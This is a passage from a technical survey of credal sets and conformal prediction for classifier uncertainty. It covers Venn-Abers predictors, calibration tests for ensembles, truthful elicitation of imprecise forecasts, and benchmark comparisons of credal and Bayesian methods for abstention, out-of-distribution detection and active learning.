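With 10,000 observations in the same proportions, the imprecise Dirichlet intervals would be about 0.0001 wide, while the conformal intervals would hardly change, so most of their width is not due to a lack of data. The conformal set also contains the distribution that makes C certain, although half of the observations were something else. Every conformal credal set contains a distribution that makes some label certain, because a label with a p-value of 1 has no upper limit on its probability. Caprio and colleagues describe the set as pushed towards the edge of the space of distributions and acknowledge that this makes it hard to learn much about the true distribution.

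They also write that the set contains the true distribution, which can't be true for every sample. If the true shares were 25%, 30% and 45%, counts of 20, 30 and 50 would be unremarkable, but the set would allow A at most 20.8%, which is below its true share. Other conformal methods offer a different guarantee, because they predict credal sets that are calibrated to contain the true label distribution.

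The implied credal set is therefore best understood as a frequency guarantee, stated for all values of α at once. It can still be a useful input to decision rules. If the second-highest p-value is below 0.5, the top label's lower probability is above 0.5 and every other label's upper probability is below 0.5. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility then all return only the top label. For the first photograph, they return "cat". The conformal region at α = 0.1 is "cat or dog", because it is meant to contain the true label.

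### Uncertainty scores from the shape of the set

The number of labels in the region is the obvious uncertainty score for a conformal prediction, but it is coarse. With K classes it can take at most K + 1 values, so many inputs get the same score. For example, the photograph with p-values of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 and another with p-values of 1, 0.12 and 0.02 both have two labels in their regions at α = 0.1, although the second photograph's runner-up is only just above α.

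Chau and colleagues propose measuring the credal set instead. The largest distance between two distributions in the set, which is also the set's maximum mean imprecision, equals the second-highest p-value. This p-value is 0.4 for the first photograph and 0.12 for the second. The generalised Hartley measure reduces to the average of log₂ of the number of labels in the region, taken over all values of α between 0 and 1. For the first photograph, the region has one label for 60% of these values, two for 30% and three for 10%, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.46 bits. For the second photograph, the measure is 0.13 bits.

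Conformal regions are nested, so once the p-values are sorted, the generalised Hartley measure needs only one term per class instead of one per subset. This makes it practical to compute for data with hundreds of classes.

These scores measure what Chau and colleagues call "total conformal uncertainty" rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. It combines randomness in the labels, errors in the model and the effect of limited calibration data. The second-highest p-value can never be below 1/(n + 1), even for a perfect classifier. If the labels are random, it can stay high however much data there is, as it does for the 10,000 observations of A, B and C.

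To test the scores, Chau and colleagues used them for selective prediction on four image collections. The nonconformity score was 1 minus the class probability, and the figures are AUARC in per cent:

| Uncertainty score | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Second-highest p-value | 86.29 | 97.69 | 83.46 | 86.17 |
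| Number of labels, α = 0.05 | 86.06 | 94.57 | 84.07 | 86.45 |
| Number of labels, α = 0.1 | 86.08 | 91.38 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
| 1 − highest class probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |
| Second-highest class probability | 86.29 | 97.68 | 83.46 | 86.17 |

The generalised Hartley measure beats the number of labels on every dataset. Against ordinary class probabilities, which need no calibration data, it has a clear lead only on ImageNetV2 and loses slightly on Tiny ImageNet. The second-highest p-value does no better than the second-highest class probability because, with this nonconformity score, it is the same quantity on a different scale.

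The lead also depends on the nonconformity score. With three other common nonconformity scores, the highest class probability did better on average than all the credal scores, in all seven combinations of data and model. So there is a good case for replacing the number of labels with a finer score, but little evidence that that score has to come from a credal set.

The number of labels in the adjusted region could be no better than chance at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at α = 0.1, this measure had an AUROC of 0.5 against CIFAR-100 images, presumably because every region contained one label. The generalised Hartley measure reached 0.862, and the entropy of the classifier's own prediction reached 0.857.

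The approach fails for predictions of a number, such as a house price. Chau and colleagues prove that, with the usual nonconformity scores, any uncertainty score that uses only the p-values is the same for every input. Suppose the 90% interval is £10,000 wide for one house and £100,000 wide for another. For both houses, some price has a p-value of 1, another price has the next value down, and so on. These prices are farther apart for the second house, so a useful score has to take the distance between them into account.

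### Venn-Abers predictors

Venn-Abers predictors use exchangeability to produce probabilities directly. They apply to questions with two possible answers, such as whether an e-mail is spam, and output two probabilities of "yes". *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) obtains them by adding the new example to the data twice, once with each label, and recalibrating each time.

The recalibration uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the classifier's score rises. On each step, the fitted probability is the share of positive examples. Suppose a fixed classifier has scored eight calibration e-mails:

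| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A new e-mail has a score of 0.65. If we add it as "not spam", it falls on a step that runs from 0.3 to 0.7, where two of the five e-mails are spam, so the first probability is 0.40. If we add it as "spam", the step runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and two of the three e-mails on it are spam, so the second probability is 0.67.

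Vovk and Petej prove that the probability computed with the true label is perfectly calibrated. Among cases where it equals 0.4, for example, 40% of the labels are positive. This holds because, when the added label is the true one, the new example is equally likely to be any of the examples on its step, and the fitted probability is the share of those examples that are positive.

Nobody knows which of the two probabilities used the true label. A predictor can also satisfy the guarantee trivially by always outputting 0 and 1, because the probability that goes with the true label is then always right. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the two probabilities are close together.

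In the simplest case, the predictor ignores the inputs and all the examples share one step. If seven out of ten e-mails were spam, it outputs 7/11 and 8/11 (0.636 and 0.727) as the probabilities of spam. These are also the endpoints of the imprecise Dirichlet interval with s = 1 for the bag that gave seven blue marbles in ten draws. The two methods agree because the hypothetical example counts as one virtual observation.

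The gap between the two probabilities usually narrows as calibration data accumulate, unlike the width of a conformal credal set. For this reason, *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), which extends the method to numerical predictions, interprets the range as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to other loss functions, and the range again shrinks to a point with more data. The original method also retrains the classifier with each added label, so if the classifier is flexible enough for one example to change its prediction, the two probabilities may stay far apart however much data there is.

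Calibration still holds only on average over all the inputs that get the same probability. For the photographs that the classifier calls cats, a Venn-Abers predictor with plenty of data would give two probabilities of "cat" very close to 0.952, the true share of cats among those photographs. Both would be better than the conformal lower bound of 0.975, which was too high. But the blurred photographs would get the same two numbers, and nobody could tell from the narrow gap between them that the true probability for those photographs is 0.5.

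## Guaranteeing and testing that the set contains the truth

A credal set is supposed to contain the true label distribution of its input, but most data give each input only one label. A photograph labelled "cat" rules out only the distributions that give "cat" a probability of zero. One label therefore can't show whether the set is right, and researchers have to collect more data or settle for a weaker claim. Three claims are easy to confuse:

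- A credal predictor is valid if its set contains the true distribution for every input.
- Its credal coverage is 90% if this holds for 90% of inputs.
- An ensemble is calibrated as a set if some mixture (weighted average) of its members' predictions is calibrated. This means that, among all the inputs for which the mixture predicts 70% cat and 30% dog, 70% are cats and 30% are dogs.

Only the last of these can be tested with one label per input, and it says the least about any particular input.

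### Calibrating on people's votes

First-order data make it possible to guarantee credal coverage. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, apply conformal prediction to distributions instead of labels:

1. Train a classifier that predicts one distribution per input. Ordinary labels are enough for this step.
2. On n calibration inputs with known label distributions, measure the distance between the prediction and the known distribution.
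3. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α) × (n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the total variation distances on nine calibration inputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.40. The eighth smallest, 0.22, is the radius of the credal set. If the classifier predicts (0.43, 0.307, 0.263), the average from the three-network example, the probability of class 1 can range from 0.21 to 0.65 within the set. The set contains the vote distribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), which is 0.07 from the prediction.

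If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over inputs. In the earlier example where 5% of the photographs were blurred, the classifier's predictions are 0.01 from the truth on the clear photographs and 0.49 on the blurred ones. With α = 0.1 and plenty of calibration data, the distance in step 3 is 0.01. Credal coverage is then 95% overall and zero on the blurred photographs.

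Part of the problem is that every input gets the same radius. Javanmardi and colleagues also try a network that predicts a Dirichlet distribution over the label distributions, and they measure fit by relative likelihood instead of distance. In three examples from ChaosNLI, with α = 0.2, the fixed radius gave sets containing 24%, 33% and 31% of all possible distributions, while the Dirichlet version gave 6%, 47% and 8%. Average coverage reached the target with both methods, as the theorem guarantees.

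In practice the "known" distributions are vote shares, and the guarantee covers the votes that a similar group of annotators would cast. Javanmardi and colleagues extend it to the true distribution if voting noise changes the score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The user then calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the radius. With two equally likely classes and 50 votes, the observed share is within about 0.14 of the true one 95% of the time. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the user therefore calibrates at 0.053 and widens the interval by 0.14 on each side. With 1,000 votes, the extra width is about 0.03 on each side.

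### A simpler score for ambiguous labels

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that makes the credal set easier to describe. Each class gets a score, for example the classifier's probability for it, and a distribution's score is the average of the class scores under that distribution. The credal set contains every distribution that scores at least a threshold τ, set from the calibration data.

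Suppose the classifier predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and τ is 0.5. The set then contains every distribution p with

0.7 × p(1) + 0.2 × p(2) + 0.1 × p(3) ≥ 0.5

This is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.667, 0, 0.333). Because the condition is linear, the set is always closed and convex.

However, a linear score is highest at a corner of the space of distributions, so any nonempty set contains the distribution that gives the top class probability 1, even if annotators disagreed about most of the calibration inputs. The set can also exclude the classifier's own prediction, which scores 0.54 here and so would be excluded at τ = 0.55. Javanmardi and colleagues tested essentially the same score and found both problems.

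Caprio and colleagues choose the smallest set of labels whose lower probability is at least 1 − δ. They prove that this set is never larger than the one from an earlier method, which collected the top labels of every distribution in the credal set. In the example, "class 1 or 2" has a lower probability of 0.667, so a 90% requirement needs all three classes. Both error rates weaken the overall guarantee, which is only 81% if the credal set contains the truth 90% of the time and the label set then has a 90% chance of containing the true label.

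For events with several classes, the paper uses the formula for interval credal sets. With four or more classes, the formula can give a value below the exact lower probability of the triangle-like set, so the label sets are safe but may be larger than necessary.

When nobody has collected annotators' votes, another model's predictions can be used instead. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) calibrates a small model's credal sets on unlabelled inputs, using a large model's predictions as the reference. The guarantee then applies to the large model's prediction, which may be wrong. In their work on evidential networks, Caprio and colleagues show that calibrating to a reference credal set lowers the guarantee for the true label by the average distance between the true distribution and the nearest member of the reference. If that distance averages 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%, but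 nobody can measure the distance without first-order data.

### The smallest label set that is safe under every member

A valid credal set, unlike a single distribution, can guarantee label coverage for each input separately. For example, if the true probabilities for an input are known to lie in 0.6–0.7 for A, 0.3–0.4 for B and 0–0.1 for C, then the prediction set {A, B} contains that input's label with probability at least 0.9.

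*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* finds the smallest such set. It gives each class k a probability b(k) of being included and solves a linear program:

minimise b(1) + … + b(K), subject to b(1) × p(1) + … + b(K) × p(K) ≥ 1 − α for every corner p of the credal set

For the convex hull of the three networks and α = 0.1, the solution always includes class 1, and it includes class 2 with probability 0.76 and class 3 with probability 0.92. The expected size is 2.68 labels. The same calculation for the averaged prediction gives 2.62, but if network C is right, that smaller set contains the label only 85% of the time. Protecting against all three networks adds only 0.06 labels to the expected size here.

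The random inclusion is awkward because two identical inputs can get different answers. Including every class with a positive b(k) avoids this but makes the sets larger.

How much the method guarantees depends on the credal set. If the set is valid, every input gets at least 90% label coverage. If credal coverage is 1 − ε, at least that share of inputs does. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the fixed-radius sets, the second guarantee was expensive:

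| Credal coverage | Inputs with at least 90% label coverage | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 6.55 |
| 80% | 93% | 1.72 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.18 |

To see why the size can jump like this, suppose the classifier is certain of one class out of ten. If the radius is 0.1, the label set needs only that class. If the radius is 0.25, any of the other nine classes might have a probability of 0.25, so each must be included at least 60% of the time, and the expected size rises to 6.4. A few hard images that raise the radius can therefore enlarge the label sets of all the easy ones.

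When nobody knows whether the credal set is valid, the paper replaces 1 − α in the linear program with an adjustable level λ. It raises λ until the label sets reach 90% coverage on enough of the calibration inputs, again using first-order data. A conformal argument then guarantees that a new input will get 90% label coverage with a chosen probability, here also 90%. The paper applied this to the convex hulls of ensembles. Each cell gives the share of inputs with at least 90% label coverage, then the average number of labels:

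| Calibration data | CIFAR-10 | ChaosNLI | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| One label per input | 52%, 1.09 | 90%, 2.35 | 77%, 1.81 |
| Vote distributions | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |

Without calibration, the ensembles' hulls miss the truth on between 39% and 67% of inputs, so they are not valid. On CIFAR-10, calibration with vote distributions fixes this, and the resulting label sets average 1.45 labels. Calibrating the label set directly therefore seems to give much smaller label sets than first building a credal set with 90% coverage. On QualityMRI, which has only two labels, the average is 1.93, so nearly every set contains both.

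Calibrating with one label per input changed nothing on CIFAR-10, probably because the uncalibrated sets already contained the recorded label 90% of the time. A single label doesn't include the disagreement found in the votes.

Ordinary conformal prediction has the same weakness. In their benchmark, Hofman and colleagues ran four standard conformal methods on three collections of first-order data, with a coverage target of 90%. Overall label coverage was between 86% and 92%, but only 61–81% of individual inputs reached 90% coverage.

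### Testing an ensemble with one label per input

Most datasets have no votes, so a direct check is out of the question. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, test instead whether any fixed mixture of an ensemble's members is calibrated:

1. Search for the mixture weights that give the lowest calibration error on the real labels.
2. Choose random weights, treat that mixture as the truth, draw artificial labels from it and compute its calibration error. Repeat this 100 times.
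3. Reject the ensemble if the lowest real error is above 95% of the artificial ones.

The artificial errors show how far the calibration error of a perfectly calibrated mixture can be from zero by chance. The test was simulated with ten models, ten classes and 100 inputs. The usual calibration error groups predictions of similar size and compares them with observed frequencies. With this error, the test mostly kept false rejections at or below the chosen rate, but with a kernel-based error it rejected calibrated sets too often. In most cases, the test was less likely to reject wider sets.

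The test was then applied to neural networks in ten combinations of architecture and data, using six datasets. Confidence calibration requires only that the probability of the top class match the accuracy, while classwise calibration requires a similar match for every class.

| Rejected, out of 10 | Confidence | Classwise |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 1 | 6 |

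The ensembles look much better than single networks, but passing depends on the best mixture of their predictions, while people use the average. On CIFAR-10, the average of one small ensemble was 83% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.168. The ensemble passed because one mixture had an error of 0.015, but that mixture was 76% accurate. A dropout network, which varies its predictions by randomly switching off neurons, also passed the confidence test on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 30%.

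A rejection doesn't prove the set is invalid either, because the best weights may differ between inputs. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for photographs taken by day and 0.6 for those taken at night. Network A predicts 0.9 by day and 0.8 at night, while network B predicts 0.7 and 0.6. The set contains the truth in both cases, because A is right by day and B is right at night. But no fixed mixture of the two is right for both groups, so the fixed-mixture test should reject the ensemble given enough data.

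*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) lets the mixture weights vary with the input. An extra neural network learns the weights on separate data, using a loss that rewards both accuracy and calibration. The test then draws artificial labels from this learned mixture rather than from random mixtures. A valid set contains the truth, which is itself a calibrated mixture of this kind, so failing the test is evidence that the set is invalid.

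In simulations with 400 test inputs, the new test's false rejection rate stayed close to the chosen rate but sometimes exceeded it, because the extra network can fail to find a calibrated mixture when one exists. The older test was usually too lenient. With several classes, the new test also detected more of the uncalibrated sets than the older test did, except when it used the kernel-based error.

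On real images, the test's result depended heavily on how it measured calibration error. Jürgens and colleagues tested ensembles of ten with two architectures. At the 5% level, the test rejected neither deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it rejected every method, including both deep ensembles, when the error was based on squared differences, but neither deep ensemble when the error was based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Of the eight dropout networks, it rejected six with the squared error and four with the Kullback–Leibler error.

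Testing with the learned weights gave the same 24 verdicts as testing the plain average. Varying the weights solves a problem in theory, but these experiments don't show that it matters for ordinary ensembles. The networks are also small and dated, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### How a useless set can pass

Passing a calibration test is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Suppose half of a collection of clear photographs show cats and half show dogs. A predictor that outputs a set containing only (0.5, 0.5) for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, because half of the photographs show cats. Its credal coverage is zero, because the true distribution for each photograph is either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

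Very wide sets also pass the test easily. Any set that contains the overall class frequencies for every input, such as the set of all distributions, will pass if the search finds the right weights. Jürgens and colleagues add the accuracy term to their loss partly to steer the search away from mixtures that only reproduce these frequencies, but they still test only whether a calibrated mixture exists.

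Reporting efficiency alongside the test result shows which sets pass because they are wide. Detecting a narrow set that is calibrated on average but wrong on each input requires first-order data or a known source of randomness.

### Why ordinary scores do not reward an honest interval

Ordinary probabilities can be judged with a single score, and a score that combined coverage and size would be similarly convenient for sets of probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Under such a rule, someone who thinks rain has a 60% chance does best in expectation by saying 60%. The natural extension would reward someone who believes the chance is between 50% and 70% for reporting exactly that range.

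Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no such rule exists. They require an honest report to have at least as high an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set, and a higher one under at least one of them. The contradiction takes two steps:

1. A forecaster who believes exactly 60% must expect a higher score from "60%" than from "50–70%".
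2. A forecaster who believes 50–70% must expect at least as high a score from "50–70%" as from "60%" under every probability in the interval, including 60%.

Both statements compare the same two reports under the same probability, so they can't both be true. If the rule only has to ensure that an honest report never scores worse than another, the score can't depend on the report at all. Singh and colleagues trace similar results to Seidenfeld and others in 2012, and describe later work showing that attempts to compromise can reward false precision. The problem resembles the one in training, where a network doesn't learn from the labels how wide its intervals should be.

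One approach is to tell the forecaster how the report will be used. A decision maker might announce that they will average the distributions in the set, or prepare for the worst one, and pay the forecaster a share of the resulting payoff. The forecaster can then rank the possible reports by applying the same rule to their own beliefs. No report does better than the honest one under this scheme, but another may do equally well. If the decision maker averages the two ends of an interval, "50–70%" and "60%" lead to the same decision and the same payment. Singh and colleagues show that honesty fails to be uniquely best under every rule that respects unanimous preferences within the credal set, including the worst-case rule that Fröhlich and Williamson studied in 2024.

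Their own solution adds a random draw. The decision maker announces a probability distribution over many possible weightings, then draws one after receiving the report. Suppose payment depends on squared error and the draw puts all the weight on the lower end. The forecaster with the interval 50–70% expects a loss of 0.25 from an honest report, which is then treated as 50%, and 0.26 from reporting "60%". If all the weight is on the upper end, the losses are 0.21 and 0.22. Averaged over all weightings, an honest report has a strictly lower expected loss than any other report.

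This approach has substantial drawbacks. The score is random, the decision maker must commit to acting on a randomly chosen weighting, and the forecaster must be willing to apply that weighting to their own beliefs. The proof also assumes that every distribution has a single best action in the decision problem. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

The rule would also make a poor benchmark score for credal predictors, because it elicits beliefs and doesn't reward width. If the true chance of rain is 60%, a report of "60%" has an expected squared error of 0.240. A report of "50–70%" has an expected squared error of about 0.243 if all weightings are equally likely, even though the interval contains the truth. A benchmark using this score would rank the single number first, so the score can't replace separate figures for coverage and efficiency.

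## Do credal sets abstain and detect novelty better than Bayesian ensembles?

In the best tests so far, credal sets are no better than ordinary ensembles at abstaining and slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though this small advantage depends on the uncertainty score. Most published comparisons can't show whether the credal set itself helps, because a paper that proposes a credal method usually trains new networks and gives them a new score before comparing them with an ordinary ensemble. If the credal method does better, the reason could be the networks, the training, the score or the credal set.

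In the 2025 comparison among credal methods, some methods produced much less accurate networks than others. Independent tests are also scarce. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists better out-of-distribution detection as an advantage of credal deep ensembles, but notes that few people have benchmarked them across domains.

### The same predictions as a distribution and as a set

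Wang and colleagues removed these differences in a controlled study from February 2026. For each input, they took four to ten predictions from the same model and represented them both as an equally weighted second-order distribution and as an interval credal set. In both cases the model's answer is the class with the highest average probability, so the two representations can differ only in how they rank inputs by uncertainty.

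Wang and colleagues scored the distribution by mutual information, label-wise variance and the Wasserstein distance, and the credal set by the generalised Hartley measure, maximum mean imprecision and the entropy difference. They tested six model families: deep ensembles of five networks, three more efficient kinds of ensemble that fit four members into one model, and two approximate Bayesian networks, each sampled ten times. They trained every model ten times for each setting.

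The choice of model matters far more than the choice of representation. In tests of distinguishing familiar ship photographs from those in other collections, the generalised Hartley measure had an AUROC of 0.940 with one kind of ensemble and 0.752 with one of the Bayesian networks. A comparison that changes both the model and the representation could easily hide a difference of 0.01 between representations, or produce one by accident.

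### Abstention is a tie

Six of the study's 14 benchmarks test selective prediction. The lymph-node images come from five Dutch medical centres, and the shifted test uses two centres whose scanners did not supply any training images. The figures are AUARC, averaged over the six model families:

| | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance | Generalised Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision | Entropy difference |
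|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, same centres | 0.9602 | 0.9625 | 0.9633 | 0.9633 | 0.9633 | 0.9594 |
| Lymph nodes, other centres | 0.9637 | 0.9669 | 0.9683 | 0.9680 | 0.9680 | 0.9613 |
| Ships | 0.9887 | 0.9899 | 0.9904 | 0.9903 | 0.9901 | 0.9848 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9807 | 0.9815 | 0.9823 | 0.9822 | 0.9819 | 0.9764 |
| Clothing | 0.9901 | 0.9910 | 0.9912 | 0.9912 | 0.9911 | 0.9874 |
| House numbers | 0.9950 | 0.9952 | 0.9953 | 0.9953 | 0.9953 | 0.9944 |

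The best distribution score and the best credal score never differ by more than 0.0003, which is three answers in 10,000 on average. On the shifted lymph-node images, the Wasserstein distance was significantly better than every other score in all six model families. The difference is therefore probably real, but too small to matter.

A tie is not very surprising on the lymph-node images, which have only two classes. With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the interval, which is the range of a few predictions. The Wasserstein distance is the average deviation of those predictions from their median. The range and the average deviation usually rank images in much the same order.

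The entropy difference came last in all six tests, although it is the most common credal score. A likely reason is that it is sensitive near certainty, so a slight disagreement between confident networks can raise it enough for the model to withhold an answer that is almost certainly right.

The study doesn't compare its six scores with an obvious alternative, ordinary confidence, which is the average probability the networks give the top class. All six scores measure epistemic uncertainty, but the chance of a wrong answer also depends on aleatoric uncertainty. The scores are zero whenever the networks agree, even if they agree that the top class is barely more likely than not. Ranking inputs by confidence would flag such inputs. The tie therefore doesn't show that either representation is better than confidence at deciding when to abstain.

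### The advantage in OOD detection

The other eight benchmarks test OOD detection. The table gives AUROC, again averaged over the six model families, with the training data named first:

| | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance | Generalised Hartley | Maximum mean imprecision | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, ships from other collections | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.852 |
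| Ships, corrupted ship images | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-10, clothing | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| Clothing, house numbers | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.922 |
| Clothing, CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| House numbers, clothing | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
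| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.973 | 0.965 |

The generalised Hartley measure is better than the Wasserstein distance on all eight, by 0.003 to 0.013. This consistent advantage for the credal set depends on that one score, since maximum mean imprecision uses the same credal sets and is worse than the Wasserstein distance on all eight. The entropy difference is erratic, coming last on both ship tests and first when a network trained on clothing has to detect CIFAR-10 images.

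The choice of score usually matters more than the choice between a distribution and a set. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein distance raises AUROC by 0.052 without any credal set. Switching to the generalised Hartley measure adds another 0.013. Comparing only mutual information with the generalised Hartley measure would show a gain of 0.065 for credal sets, but an ordinary ensemble can achieve about four fifths of that gain.

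The generalised Hartley measure probably does better because it takes into account how many classes remain plausible, whereas maximum mean imprecision uses only the widest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of a single event. An unfamiliar image may leave many classes plausible. But the generalised Hartley measure is infeasible to compute for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the score that gives credal sets their advantage isn't available for many practical problems.

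### A broader benchmark

The *probly* benchmark of November 2026 covers more methods and includes ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods with a single network, using total uncertainty for abstention and epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. Near-OOD images show things that resemble the training classes, while far-OOD images are less similar, such as textures for ImageNet and house numbers for CIFAR-10. The table gives AUARC for abstention and AUROC for detection, averaged over three runs:

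| | ImageNet, abstention | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, abstention | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
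| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.988 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Decalibration, α = 0.5 | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.600 |

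On ImageNet, only six of the 23 methods abstain better than an ordinary single network, as measured by AUARC: three credal methods, the deep ensemble, the Bayesian neural network, and a single network that checks how typical an input's internal features are. The deep ensemble scores highest, but it leads the ordinary network by only 0.008, and part of that lead may come from more accurate predictions. Ensembles took about 25 hours to train, compared with three for a single network.

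The credal wrapper and the deep ensemble use the same ten trained networks, so they provide a second fairly controlled comparison. The ensemble is slightly better at abstention on ImageNet, while the wrapper is better in all four OOD columns, by 0.008 to 0.024. However, the ensemble's OOD score is mutual information and the wrapper's is the entropy difference. In the controlled study, the Wasserstein distance did at least as well as mutual information on every OOD test, so using it to score the ensemble might reduce the wrapper's lead.

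Hofman and colleagues also compared different scores on the same networks. For the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the AUROC was 0.948 with mutual information, 0.938 with label-wise variance, and 0.877 with a score based on disagreement with the ensemble's chosen class. The last score did worse because it is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class. Changing the abstention score in the same way made almost no difference.

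*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) both rank mutual information as the best of three similar scores for OOD detection. Neither comparison includes the Wasserstein distance, so they don't contradict the controlled study. For abstention, the second paper instead recommends matching the score to the loss used to count errors. For accuracy, that means withholding answers whose top class has a low probability.

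This rule is the best one if the probabilities are accurate, but real networks' probabilities often aren't. With the deep ensemble on ImageNet, the average error rate among the answers given was 6.76% under this rule and 6.55% when answers were withheld based on entropy.

For someone who needs one method for several tasks, Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles, because they are consistently among the best.

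### Would other credal sets do better?

An objection to the controlled study is that both representations use the same predictions, so the credal set can't contain a plausible model that the ensemble missed. The study therefore tests a way of summarising networks, not the credal methods that train networks to differ. The *probly* benchmark includes two such methods. Relative likelihood has the best near-OOD score on ImageNet, but only by 0.006, and it doesn't beat the wrapper in any other column. Credal Bayesian deep learning does well on ImageNet and poorly on CIFAR-10.

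This only partly answers the objection. The benchmark uses relative likelihood at α = 1, which admits the least variety. On ImageNet, the members of the deep ensemble also start from the same pretrained weights, so they may differ less than networks trained from scratch. Decalibration's low scores are also partly due to its settings, since its OOD detection was much better at α = 1 in earlier tests.

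The controlled study also tested only interval credal sets. The convex hull of the same predictions can be much smaller when there are many classes, which could change the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision considerably. In the *probly* benchmark, credal ensembling uses the convex hull and the wrapper uses intervals, and their results differ by at most 0.003. But both methods use the entropy difference, so how the smaller set affects the other scores remains untested.

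### Choosing which examples to label

In theory, epistemic uncertainty should be more useful for active learning than for abstention. Hofman and colleagues tested active learning on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets. One describes printed or handwritten letters in 26 classes, and the other is synthetic. In each round, the model selected more examples to label and was then retrained from scratch.

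The baseline is margin sampling with a single network. It chooses the examples for which the two most probable classes have the closest probabilities, and needs neither an ensemble nor a credal set. The figures are test accuracy averaged over the rounds:

| | Letters | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
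| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Credal wrapper, epistemic uncertainty | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Credal wrapper, total uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

Margin sampling is clearly the best method on the synthetic table. The wrapper's epistemic score does better there than the ensemble's, but both do worse than a single network trained on randomly chosen examples. In Hofman and colleagues' own figures for the letters, a few methods score slightly higher than margin sampling, including dropout at 0.963, although they write that no method beats it on either table. The better methods differ so little that this hardly changes the conclusion. Adding label smoothing, a simple change to the training targets, raised margin sampling to 0.971.

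The ensembles clearly lead on CIFAR-10, but mostly because they are better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen examples, they performed as well as the single network did with margin sampling.

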